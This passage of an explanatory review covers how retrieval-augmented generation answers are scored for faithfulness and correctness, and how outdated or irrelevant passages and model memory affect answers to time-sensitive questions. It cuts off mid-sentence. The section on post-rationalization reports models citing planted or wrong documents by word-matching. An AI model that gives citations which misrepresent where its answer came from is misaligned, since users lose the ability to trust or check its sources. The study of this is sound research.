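# Retrieved evidence and the faithfulness of language-model answers: how many passages, and how long?

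## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful, correct or helpful?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages of text and a language model writes an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced it in 2020. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say that RAG addresses two weaknesses of language models: their knowledge stops at the end of training, and they produce plausible but false statements. Assistants such as ChatGPT do something similar when they search the web before replying.

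Anyone who builds a system that answers from retrieved passages has to choose how many passages to give the model and how long each should be. Comparing these choices requires a way to judge the answers, which could be faithfulness, correctness or helpfulness. An answer is faithful to the extent that the supplied passages support its claims. It is correct if it agrees with the truth on the date of the question. It is helpful if it meets the user's need fully and directly. An answer often meets one of these standards but not another, especially when the facts have changed since the passages were written.

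### From documents to an answer

Bal and Puhan's system for medical questions follows the usual order of work.

1. A program splits the documents into passages. Bal and Puhan started with 40,181 texts from PubMed, an index of medical research, and cut them into 45,491 passages of up to 512 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Neighboring passages overlap by 50 tokens, which makes it less likely that a cut destroys a sentence the answer needs.
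2. The system searches. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are closest. Some systems add or substitute BM25, an older method that matches words and does well on exact names.
3. A second model ranks the candidates. It is slower, because it processes the question and a passage together, so in Bal and Puhan's setup it scores only the 30 best results of the search. Simpler systems do without it.
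4. The system keeps the top k passages, here 10, and discards the rest.
5. It places those passages in the prompt with the question and some instructions. Bal and Puhan told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, to cite them, and to admit it when the evidence was insufficient.
6. The model, GPT-4o-mini in this case, generates the answer.

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, and its size varies a good deal between studies. Ten passages of 512 tokens come to about 5,100 tokens at most. In *RAGCHECKER*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used 20 passages of 300 tokens, about 6,000 in all. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used five passages of 100 tokens.

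Time-sensitive questions, whose right answer depends on when they are asked, need the search step most. A model's training data ends on a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. Its parametric memory, which is what it can state without any passage, can't include anything that happened later. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a cutoff of June 2026 and was released on September 1, so its training data ended at least two months before release. Anthropic gives the same cutoff for the newer Fable 5.2.

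Facts from before the cutoff can also become outdated. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gained more than 200,000 entries in a decade. Its maintainers later changed more than 30,000 of them. A model may have learned the old version of a changed entry, and a search may fetch that version too. A passage is outdated if it was true when its author wrote it but later events have made it untrue.

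### Scores that count claims

Ru and colleagues built RAGChecker, a set of scores based on single claims instead of whole answers. A judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims. The reference answer is a complete and correct answer that the testers prepared beforehand. The judge model then checks whether a given text supports each claim. Judge models make mistakes, but if we assume for now that their verdicts are correct, every score is a simple fraction.

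Two of the fractions describe the search. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim of the reference answer.

$$\text{claim recall}=\frac{\text{reference claims that some passage supports}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

$$\text{context precision}=\frac{\text{relevant passages}}{k}$$

Low claim recall means that needed evidence never reached the model. Low context precision means that much of what did reach it was useless.

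The next group describes what the model did with the passages.

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{answer claims that some passage supports}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

$$\text{relevant noise sensitivity}=\frac{\text{wrong answer claims that a relevant passage supports}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

$$\text{irrelevant noise sensitivity}=\frac{\text{wrong answer claims that an irrelevant passage supports}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

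$$\text{hallucination}=\frac{\text{wrong answer claims that no passage supports}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

$$\text{self-knowledge}=\frac{\text{correct answer claims that no passage supports}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

$$\text{context utilization}=\frac{\text{reference claims present in both the passages and the answer}}{\text{reference claims present in the passages}}$$

RAGChecker measures correctness by precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports), recall (the share of the reference answer's claims that the answer contains) and their harmonic mean, F1.

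Here, "wrong" means that the reference answer does not support the claim. A true claim that the reference omits therefore counts against the answer. If the reference is out of date, an outdated answer scores better than a current one.

The names are not standard either. Zhou and colleagues use "context precision" for a quantity that also depends on order. At each relevant passage, they calculate the share of passages up to that rank that are relevant, then average those shares. If two of four passages are relevant, the result is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 100% when they are at ranks 1 and 2, and (1/3 + 2/4) / 2 = 42% when they are at ranks 3 and 4. RAGChecker's formula gives 50% in both cases.

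### An example: who heads the company?

Suppose that on December 1, 2026 someone asks who heads Orrin Freight, an invented company. Ines Duarte, formerly the finance director, replaced Peter Holm as chief executive on March 2, 2026. The reference answer has four claims: Duarte is the chief executive, she took office on March 2, 2026, she joined the company in 2015, and the board appointed her for four years. The search returns four passages, two of them outdated.

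| Passage | Content | Status | Reference claims in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Press release, March 2026: Duarte became chief executive on March 2 | current | chief executive; date |
| P2 | Staff profile, 2024: Duarte joined in 2015 and is finance director | outdated | joined in 2015 |
| P3 | Trade article, 2023: Peter Holm heads the company, which employs 3,000 people | outdated | none |
| P4 | Notice, October 2026: the company has opened a warehouse in Gdańsk | current | none |

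P4 is a distractor, a passage that is on the question's topic but does not help answer it. The model writes a five-claim answer from these four passages.

| Claim in the answer | Correct? | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Duarte is the chief executive | yes | P1 |
| She took office on March 2, 2026 | yes | P1 |
| She is also the finance director | no, she gave up that post | P2 |
| The company employs 3,000 people | no, it now has 4,500 | P3 |
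| She trained as an engineer | no, she trained as a lawyer | none |

The scores follow by counting.

| Score | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 3 of 4 reference claims | 75% |
| Context precision | 2 of 4 passages | 50% |
| Faithfulness | 4 of 5 answer claims | 80% |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Hallucination | 1 of 5 | 20% |
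| Self-knowledge | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Context utilization | 2 of 3 reference claims in the passages | 67% |
| Precision | 2 of 5 answer claims | 40% |
| Recall | 2 of 4 reference claims | 50% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of 40% and 50% | 44% |

The answer is 80% faithful and 40% correct. The gap comes from the two claims that the model copied accurately from old passages. P2 counts as relevant although it is outdated, because Duarte did join in 2015 and the formulas don't take dates into account.

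If each wrong claim falls into only one of the noise and hallucination categories, the definitions imply a relation that is easy to miss:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\text{precision}-\text{self-knowledge}+\text{both noise sensitivities}$$

In the example, this gives 40 − 0 + 20 + 20 = 80. Ru and colleagues' averages for GPT-4 with BM25 search fit the same formula, with 61.0 − 3.4 + 26.2 + 4.1 = 87.9. Faithfulness can therefore rise because the model takes more correct claims from the passages or because it takes more errors from them, and the faithfulness score alone does not distinguish between the two.

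A shorter answer to the same question, "Peter Holm heads Orrin Freight", is completely faithful but wrong. P3 supports it, so faithfulness is 100%, precision is 0%, and hallucination is also 0% because the error comes from P3. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) report a similar real case in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They told an OpenAI model with web search that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had held the job since March 1, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that Chriss was chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site.

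If the search had missed P1 and returned only the other three passages, a model with a June 2026 cutoff might still have had the March appointment in parametric memory and replied "Ines Duarte heads Orrin Freight". That answer is correct but unfaithful, with 100% precision, 0% faithfulness and 100% self-knowledge. The user cannot check it against anything the system retrieved. It is also correct only because the appointment came before the model's cutoff. If Duarte had taken over in September, the same reliance on memory would have produced Holm's name.

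"Orrin Freight opened a warehouse in Gdańsk in October 2026" is true and faithful to P4, but it is unhelpful because it doesn't answer the question. Helpfulness has no claim-level definition as clear as the one for faithfulness, and studies often measure answer relevance instead. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes the usual method. A judge model reads only the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. An embedding model then turns these and the original question into lists of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the original. The warehouse answer would score poorly. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case with a basic RAG system on the vulnerability catalogue, where faithfulness was 0.70 and answer relevance was 0.01. However, the method does not check whether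 an answer is true, so "Peter Holm heads Orrin Freight" would score very well whether or not it was true.

Refusals need their own scoring rule because "I don't know" is unhelpful if the passages contain the answer but right if they don't. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, gives a refusal a fixed score of 0 when the passages contain an answer to the question and 1 when they don't.

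### Supported, or merely not contradicted

All the formulas above count a claim as faithful only if a passage supports it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness that way, and so does RAGAS, an open-source toolkit by Es and colleagues. Another popular toolkit, DeepEval, has a laxer test. On the page for DeepEval's *Faithfulness* metric, a claim counts as truthful if it does not contradict any fact in the retrieved passages. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, a port of the tool, spells out the consequence:

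$$\text{contradiction-based score}=\frac{\text{supported claims}+\text{claims the passages do not mention}}{\text{all answer claims}}$$

Under this formula, Duarte's invented engineering degree passes because no passage mentions her education. The true claim that she is the chief executive may fail, because P1, the press release, supports it but P3, the old article, contradicts it. The answer scores 100% if the judge model relies on the press release and 80% if it relies on the old article. The support-based score is also 80%, but because a different claim fails. Contradiction-based scoring is therefore awkward for time-sensitive questions, since an up-to-date answer will contradict any outdated passage in the context.

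Bal and Puhan showed how far the lax test can mislead. When they ran GPT-4o-mini on 250 medical questions without passages, its DeepEval faithfulness score was 0.978, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 it scored with passages. They explain that an empty context contains nothing for an answer to contradict. Answer relevance on the same runs was 0.287 without passages and 0.658 to 0.701 with them. A support-based score would have been zero without passages, because there was no text to support any claim.

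Support-based scoring has the opposite fault, because it treats harmless sentences as failures. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, RAGAS gave all twenty hand-labelled responses less than full marks, including five that the author considered clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. That is reasonable for checking whether an answer stays within its context, but not when the best answer includes an admission of ignorance.

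If the answer is fixed and the judge is perfect, adding passages to the context can never lower a support-based score or raise a contradiction-based one. A new passage may support or contradict a claim, but it cannot remove the support or contradiction that another passage provides. Two studies of the same change in k could therefore report opposite trends in "faithfulness" without disagreeing about any answer. Knowing which toolkit a study used does not always show which kind of score it reports. DeepEval's documentation includes an option that stops giving credit for ambiguous claims, a newer mode that gives support more weight than the absence of contradiction, and an FAQ that describes the metric as if it required support.

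### The passage, the citation and the cause

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for three different relations between an answer and its sources. Passage support, which RAGAS and RAGChecker measure, means that at least one passage in the context backs the claim. Citation support means that the page the answer cites for a claim backs that claim. Causal use means that the model made the claim because of the passage.

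An answer can have passage support without citation support if the model cites the wrong source. Suppose the answer reads "Duarte is the chief executive" and cites P3. The answer has passage support because P1 is in the context, but it lacks citation support because P3 names Holm. Citation scores can also test either whether the cited source supports the answer or whether it contradicts it. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value in the answer. A stale answer that cites an equally stale page passes their test, so they track stale answers separately.

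Causal use is the hardest to establish. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The usual checks stop at the second condition. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany has "Berlin" in parametric memory, so it can write the answer first and then attach whatever document fits. If that document names Berlin as the capital, the citation is indistinguishable from a faithful one. The model may also pick a document about Berlin's nightlife. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalization.

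They propose two tests. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or switch to other evidence. For Orrin Freight, one could replace Duarte's name in P1 with a made-up one and ask again. If the answer and its citation stay the same, P1 was not the source. Second, adding irrelevant text should not change the citations. Wallat and colleagues ran this second test on Command R+, a model built for RAG. They took short phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, and appended them to documents that the model had not cited for those phrases. The model then cited the document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it.

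Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison with the same context without the planted words. In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better overall.

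The gap between 57% and 14% has several possible causes. The models differ, and Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. The lower figure comes from the better-controlled study, but that study covers only one small model and models derived from it. When a citation moves to a cartoon, it shows that the model placed the citation by matching words, but the model may still have taken Ledger's name from the right article and only mislabelled it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the citation can't be trusted than that the answer came from memory.

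This matters for any experiment that varies k. Suppose a model ignores its passages and writes every answer from memory. Its answers stay the same as k grows, but a longer context is more likely to contain the claims in them. Passage support therefore rises even though the passages have no effect on the answers.

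## Does retrieval improve answers to questions whose answers change over time?

Asking a model the same questions with and without passages is the most direct way to test whether the passages affect its answers. Researchers have done this for changing facts since 2023, and accuracy nearly always rises when the model can search. The size of the gain varies widely, though, and some models still give the old answer even when the passages contain the new one.

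### GPT-4 with and without Google

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. For example, the answer to a question about which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II kept is permanent, while the answer to one about Brad Pitt's most recent film usually changes within a year. Other questions contain a false premise, which the model has to point out. In April 2023 the researchers put the 500 test questions to a range of models and graded the replies by hand.

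Each reply received two grades, one in relaxed mode and one in strict mode. In relaxed mode, only the main answer has to be right. In strict mode, every other claim in the reply must also be true and up to date. A refusal gets no credit in either mode.

GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Vu and colleagues' method, FreshPrompt, sends the question to Google and puts ten results in the prompt with their dates, oldest first. When they varied the number of results, using more helped. The Strict scores were as follows.

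| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |

Google's answer box or top snippet scored 39.6% without a language model, so the search engine alone doesn't account for the result. Fresher facts only partly explain the gain, since it was 30 points even on questions whose answers never change. Part of the gain on fast-changing questions also comes from GPT-4 attempting more of them, since it refused 60% without search.

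With search, GPT-4's score under Relaxed grading rose from 46.4% to 77.8%, and the gap between its Relaxed and Strict scores shrank from 17.8 points to 2.2. A reply that passes Relaxed but fails Strict almost always has the right main answer and something false or outdated next to it. "Ines Duarte heads Orrin Freight, and she trained as an engineer" would be such a reply if the second claim were false. Replies with this flaw made up 38% of GPT-4's right answers without search and about 3% with it.

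The graders compared replies with real-world facts rather than with the passages, so this does not quite measure faithfulness. They penalized a false added claim whether the model invented it or copied it from an old page, and they accepted a true one even if it came from the model's memory.

It is also unclear how much search itself shrank the gap. FreshPrompt includes five worked examples with concise answers, which plain GPT-4 did not get, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to add something false. When Vu and colleagues made the example answers longer, the Strict score fell from 75.6% to 73.0%. Perplexity, a commercial answer engine that searched the web, still had a gap of 14 points, so a system can evidently use search and still add many false claims.

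### Newer models, newer facts

FreshQA has become much easier for models to answer from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on a recent version without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% overall, about what GPT-4 reached in 2023 only with Google search, and 46.8% on the fast-changing questions. The questions stay the same from year to year, and many answers change slowly or predictably. Comparisons that reuse these questions can therefore understate how much search helps with facts absent from a model's training data.

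Zhang and colleagues' own test uses 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Nine models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of them correctly without search. With up to five searches and five page visits, they scored between 27.0% and 84.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking gained the most (74.5 percentage points) and GPT-OSS-120B the least (17). Some of the correct answers without search were good guesses. For example, several models inferred that the CIA was probably the US agency that had struck a dock in Venezuela.

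Scores also depended on the search software used with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% in Zhang and colleagues' own search program but 40.0% through Anthropic's search service, while GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% in their program and 90.0% through OpenAI's service. The researchers could only speculate about the reasons.

However, they left out any question whose answer might change later. A question about an event that has just happened has no older answer for a search to return or a model to have learned. "Who heads the company?" is a different problem because it can have older answers that are now wrong.

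*DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) tested harder questions, whose answers can change from one day to the next. For example, LeBron James's career points total was 41,509 on February 4, 2025 and 41,540 the next day. A program finds values that editors have just changed in Wikipedia's fact boxes, has a language model write a question about each, and takes the correct answer for any date from the revision history. The test asked for values as of January 19, 2025. Qwen2.5-72B answered 13.9% of the questions correctly without search, 28.6% with search snippets (the few lines of text under each result), and 49.2% with the full text of the pages. Splitting the pages into passages and reranking them by relevance raised accuracy to 51.3%.

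Search more than tripled accuracy but still left about half the answers wrong. The model's answer contained the correct value for 69.3% of the questions whose value stayed the same after the week they were written, but for only 30.2% of those whose value changed again.

Using dates to guide the search made answers less accurate here. Adding the date to the search query cut accuracy from 51.3% to 41.6%. Favoring passages from pages modified shortly before the target date cut it to 36.6%. Cheng and Dou suggest that search engines handle dated queries badly. They also point out that many pages give no modification date, and that a page's modification date is not the date from which its facts hold, since fixing a typo in an old article makes it look new.

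A more recent test covers stronger models, though their makers have since replaced several of them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing sets, including 49 multi-step questions from FreshQA. With search, scores rose from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two open models improved only slightly, Gemma 4 31B by 2.1 points and Qwen3-8B by 4.2.

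These scores are probably a little low. Hu and colleagues calculated accuracy against the original reference answers and later found that some had gone out of date, so a model could lose credit for giving the current answer.

They also gave two models different search tools, using a second model as a go-between where a company doesn't offer its tool to outsiders.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
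|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four tools than with none. Its training data ran to August 2025 and most of the questions concern 2025 or earlier, so it could already answer many of them without a tool. With Tavily, it scored about the same as a much smaller model that could answer far fewer without one. Mediocre results seem to have displaced correct answers the model would have given without them, although GPT-5.4 may also be better at using its own tool.

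To see where the remaining errors arise, Hu and colleagues first check whether the search found the evidence needed for the answer. They then rerun the model with only that evidence and, if it answers correctly, run it again with the other search results added. A single failure can involve mistakes both during and after retrieval. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures they reviewed involved a mistake after retrieval, and 27.8% involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The samples are small, since the percentages and significance tests together imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

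### When the right page is always on the list

Walters and colleagues largely controlled for search quality. They assembled 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. The facts cover drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior executives (13) and chemical hazard classifications (8). For 223 of them, seven model configurations received the same ten results from Brave Search and could open the pages. For 62 facts, the page with the right answer was not among the ten, so the researchers put it there.

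In one task, models checked a claim that stated either the current or the outdated value. Without search, accuracy was between 46% and 58%, close to chance. Search raised it by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. On open questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", accuracy with search was between 85.8% and 95.4%. The researchers estimated accuracy on open questions without search at 23.3%, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

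These percentages exclude replies in which the model declined to answer, which favors models that decline more often. The highest score was 95.4%, from gpt-oss-20b, which got 165 of its 173 answers right. GLM-5.3-Flash scored slightly lower, at 94.4%, but gave more correct answers, 201 out of 213.

The models often answered from snippets without opening a page, and 6.4% of those answers (87 of 1,366) were stale. The rate was 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened and 1.7% when it opened a page but didn't cite it, so opening the page seems to matter more than citing it.

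The models chose when to open a search result, and the weakest, Qwen3-8b, did so least often. It opened nothing in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The pooled figures therefore mix the effect of reading with differences in ability. They also mix topics. In sports, the open models' snippet-only answers were stale 20.2% of the time. Sports snippets can easily mislead, because 72% of the result lists showed the player's new club in a snippet and 70% showed the old one. Less reading did not always mean worse answers. With its own search tool, Luna relied on snippets alone in 53.6% of cases, against 9.9% with the fixed results, yet its accuracy on open questions was slightly higher (93.5% against 91.8%).

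A controlled test by Walters and colleagues gives better evidence. For each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026, they asked three models whether a claim naming the athlete's former club was accurate. The table shows how often each model wrongly said it was.

| What the model received | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
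| Ten search results to explore | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

With the page in its prompt, gemma-4-31b no longer made the error. In all 14 of its failures with search, it had not opened any page. qwen3-8b still made 8 errors with the page in its prompt, down from 16.

In the first row, Qwen3-8b endorsed only one stale claim with no evidence, so search made this error far more common by giving the model grounds for it. That result doesn't show that the model knew about the transfers. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that rejects or declines to verify everything gets a perfect score. The step from the second row to the third both supplies the right page and removes the other nine results, so some of the benefit may come from removing those results.

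When a model searches and reads in several steps, the original question ends up far above the latest page. To test the effect of this order, Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened. On the rerun, 41 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning switched on. Since the rerun covered only failures, some of the recoveries may be due to chance.

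### Why an old answer can win

A stale answer can be hard to trace to its source, as when the model Luna wrongly confirmed Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive. PayPal (2026) had announced the change of chief executive on February 3 and named Jamie Miller as interim chief until March 1, so the right answer changed twice within a month. Luna's training data ended on February 16, so nearly all of it came from before the announcement. Its only search was limited to PayPal's own site and included Chriss's name in the query. Luna's memory, its query and the old article it cited could each have led it to the wrong name, and we can't tell from the search record which one did.

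Researchers test whether a model relies on memory or context by making the two conflict. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because small ones had never learned some of the facts. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, every model followed the context more often. The wording of the question mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question alone shifted the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

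In that test, a model that answered from memory was right. If the new statement is a genuine update, answering from memory makes the model wrong, and the form of the sentence doesn't show which case applies.

When a single clear passage conflicts with a model's memory, the model usually follows the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in at least 94% of cases when they had one source and nothing in the prompt evoked the conflicting memory. The paper also cites earlier work in which even an irrelevant passage led six models to disregard a correct memory more than 60% of the time. This is consistent with GPT-5.4's losses with the weaker search tools.

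*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote paper, reports that how changeable a fact is was the strongest and most consistent predictor that context would fail to change a model's answer, ahead of how well known the fact is. The proposed explanation is that training data contains several versions of such a fact, so the model learns conflicting versions. If this holds generally, retrieved passages have the least influence on questions about changing facts, which need them most.

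Walters and colleagues tried to track how candidate answers compete inside three open models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, and converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of which answer scores highest at each layer. The researchers used it and a related method, the Jacobian lens, on questions about player transfers.

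Both prompts about the footballer Anthony Gordon asked which club he plays for and included a list of facts with an outdated line saying that he played for Newcastle United. One prompt also included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. Two differences measure the page's effect.

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\text{score(new club, with page)}-\text{score(new club, without page)}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}}=\text{score(old club, with page)}-\text{score(old club, without page)}$$

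At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle. The table shows logit-lens averages over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ between models, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Model | New club, model updated | New club, model failed | Old club, model updated | Old club, model failed |
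|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b (62 updated, 9 failed) | +19.03 | +5.67 | −21.19 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b (23 updated, 34 failed) | +2.34 | +0.92 | −2.39 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b (40 updated, 13 failed) | +9.46 | +3.42 | −7.39 | −2.41 |

The page raised the new club's score even in the failures, so the models had not ignored it. But it raised that score less than in the successes, and it lowered the old club's score much less. In qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically led early in the upper layers and then lost its lead in the last few. In gemma-4-31b, the old club's score rose first and stayed ahead.

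In the failures, the old club finishes ahead almost by definition, because the last layers produce the answer. The more informative result is that the evidence had a measurable effect but not enough to change the answer. This result comes from only one kind of fact and, for gemma-4-31b, only nine failures. The lens also tracks only the first token of each distinctive word in a club's name. In a third to a half of replies, the model began with some other token, though the lens reading still agreed with the final answer about 85% of the time.

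The analysis is also purely observational. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests an intervention, although on models that answer without passages. It covers only facts for which a model has demonstrably learned the newer version but gives the older one by default. Replacing the model's internal state at one upper layer with the state from a prompt with a time cue reversed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases. A model can thus hold both versions in memory, and a change at an upper layer can determine which one it gives.

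The experiment with players' clubs can't show how much the model's memory contributes when a passage is present, because the prompt also stated the old club. The new page conflicted with that statement as well as with whatever was in the model's memory. Search results often create the same situation by returning an outdated page and a current one together.

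## What happens when the retrieved passages are outdated, irrelevant or incomplete?

Even a good search returns passages of mixed quality. In *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators labelled more than 35,000 passages that a search system had fetched for 2,366 questions. They judged that 31.2% of the passages answered the question, 26.4% gave related information, 26.6% were irrelevant and 7.8% were outdated. They marked the remaining 8.0% as unknown. The researchers chose some passages at random to make the test harder, so ordinary search results may be somewhat cleaner. Outdated passages were the smallest group, but other experiments suggest that each one does more harm than an irrelevant passage.

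### An old passage beside a current one

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, measured this harm using facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in July 2024 and the Denver Nuggets in August. The researchers generated 96,124 questions from such changes, each with a current and an outdated passage, and tested three open models on 10,000 of them. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

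Every model in the table received two passages. One contained the current answer, and the other was either a distractor or an outdated version of the fact.

| Model | Correct, with distractor | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with distractor | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
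| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

In the remaining replies, the model expressed uncertainty. The number of passages is the same, so the extra errors come from the second passage's content. Even with six distractors and no outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.6% of the questions correctly.

The order of the two passages also affected the models in opposite ways. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 90.1% of the time with the newer passage first and 75.1% with it last. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 42.1% and 70.0%. FreshPrompt puts the newest result last, which was the worse order for Llama 3.1 70B here.

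Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether the models could classify passages as current or outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both passages correctly, 4.2% of its answers were wrong. When it classified the old passage as outdated but failed to classify the new one as current, 35.9% were wrong. So correctly classifying a passage as outdated isn't enough to stop a model from using it.

The old and new passages came from versions of the same article, so they were much more alike than two unrelated web pages. The models are also fairly weak by current standards. Cao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Re3*, tested a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from HoH. It answered 59.0% correctly with ordinary search results and 63.4% after a filter removed the passages it classified as superseded. This modest gain shows that outdated passages still led a much newer model to get some answers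 wrong, even with a prompt to favor recent documents.

Cao and colleagues also built a harder test, Re² Bench, with about 1.3 million items on traffic collisions in New York, COVID-19 statistics and weather forecasts. The forecasts are the most useful here because those issued on different days can cover the same place and date, and only the latest counts as correct. An ordinary embedding search put the right document among the top five for 56.3% of the weather questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 49.8% correctly. A search method that takes dates into account raised the first figure to 73.0%, but accuracy fell to 42.4%. It may also have returned more of the conflicting forecasts, though that can't be confirmed from these scores.

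Most of the improvement from Re3, Cao and colleagues' own system, came from finding the right documents. Its search component alone raised accuracy on the weather questions from 49.8% to 84.5%, while its filter for superseded passages alone raised it to 54.4%. Together they raised it to 87.3%. The filter also relies on the latest document being right, an assumption that fails if that document contains an error or the user asks what last week's forecast was.

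### Faithful to a passage that no longer applies

If the search misses the current passage, the model may have only an outdated one. In HoH, this was worse than retrieving neither version, because the models mostly admitted uncertainty when they had no evidence but often gave a confident wrong answer when they had outdated evidence.

A model may abandon a correct answer when it is given an outdated passage. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules in medicine, law, software or online platform policy had changed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies. The researchers asked each question without a passage, then again with a short statement of the old position and its year. They counted only the questions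 that the model had answered correctly the first time.

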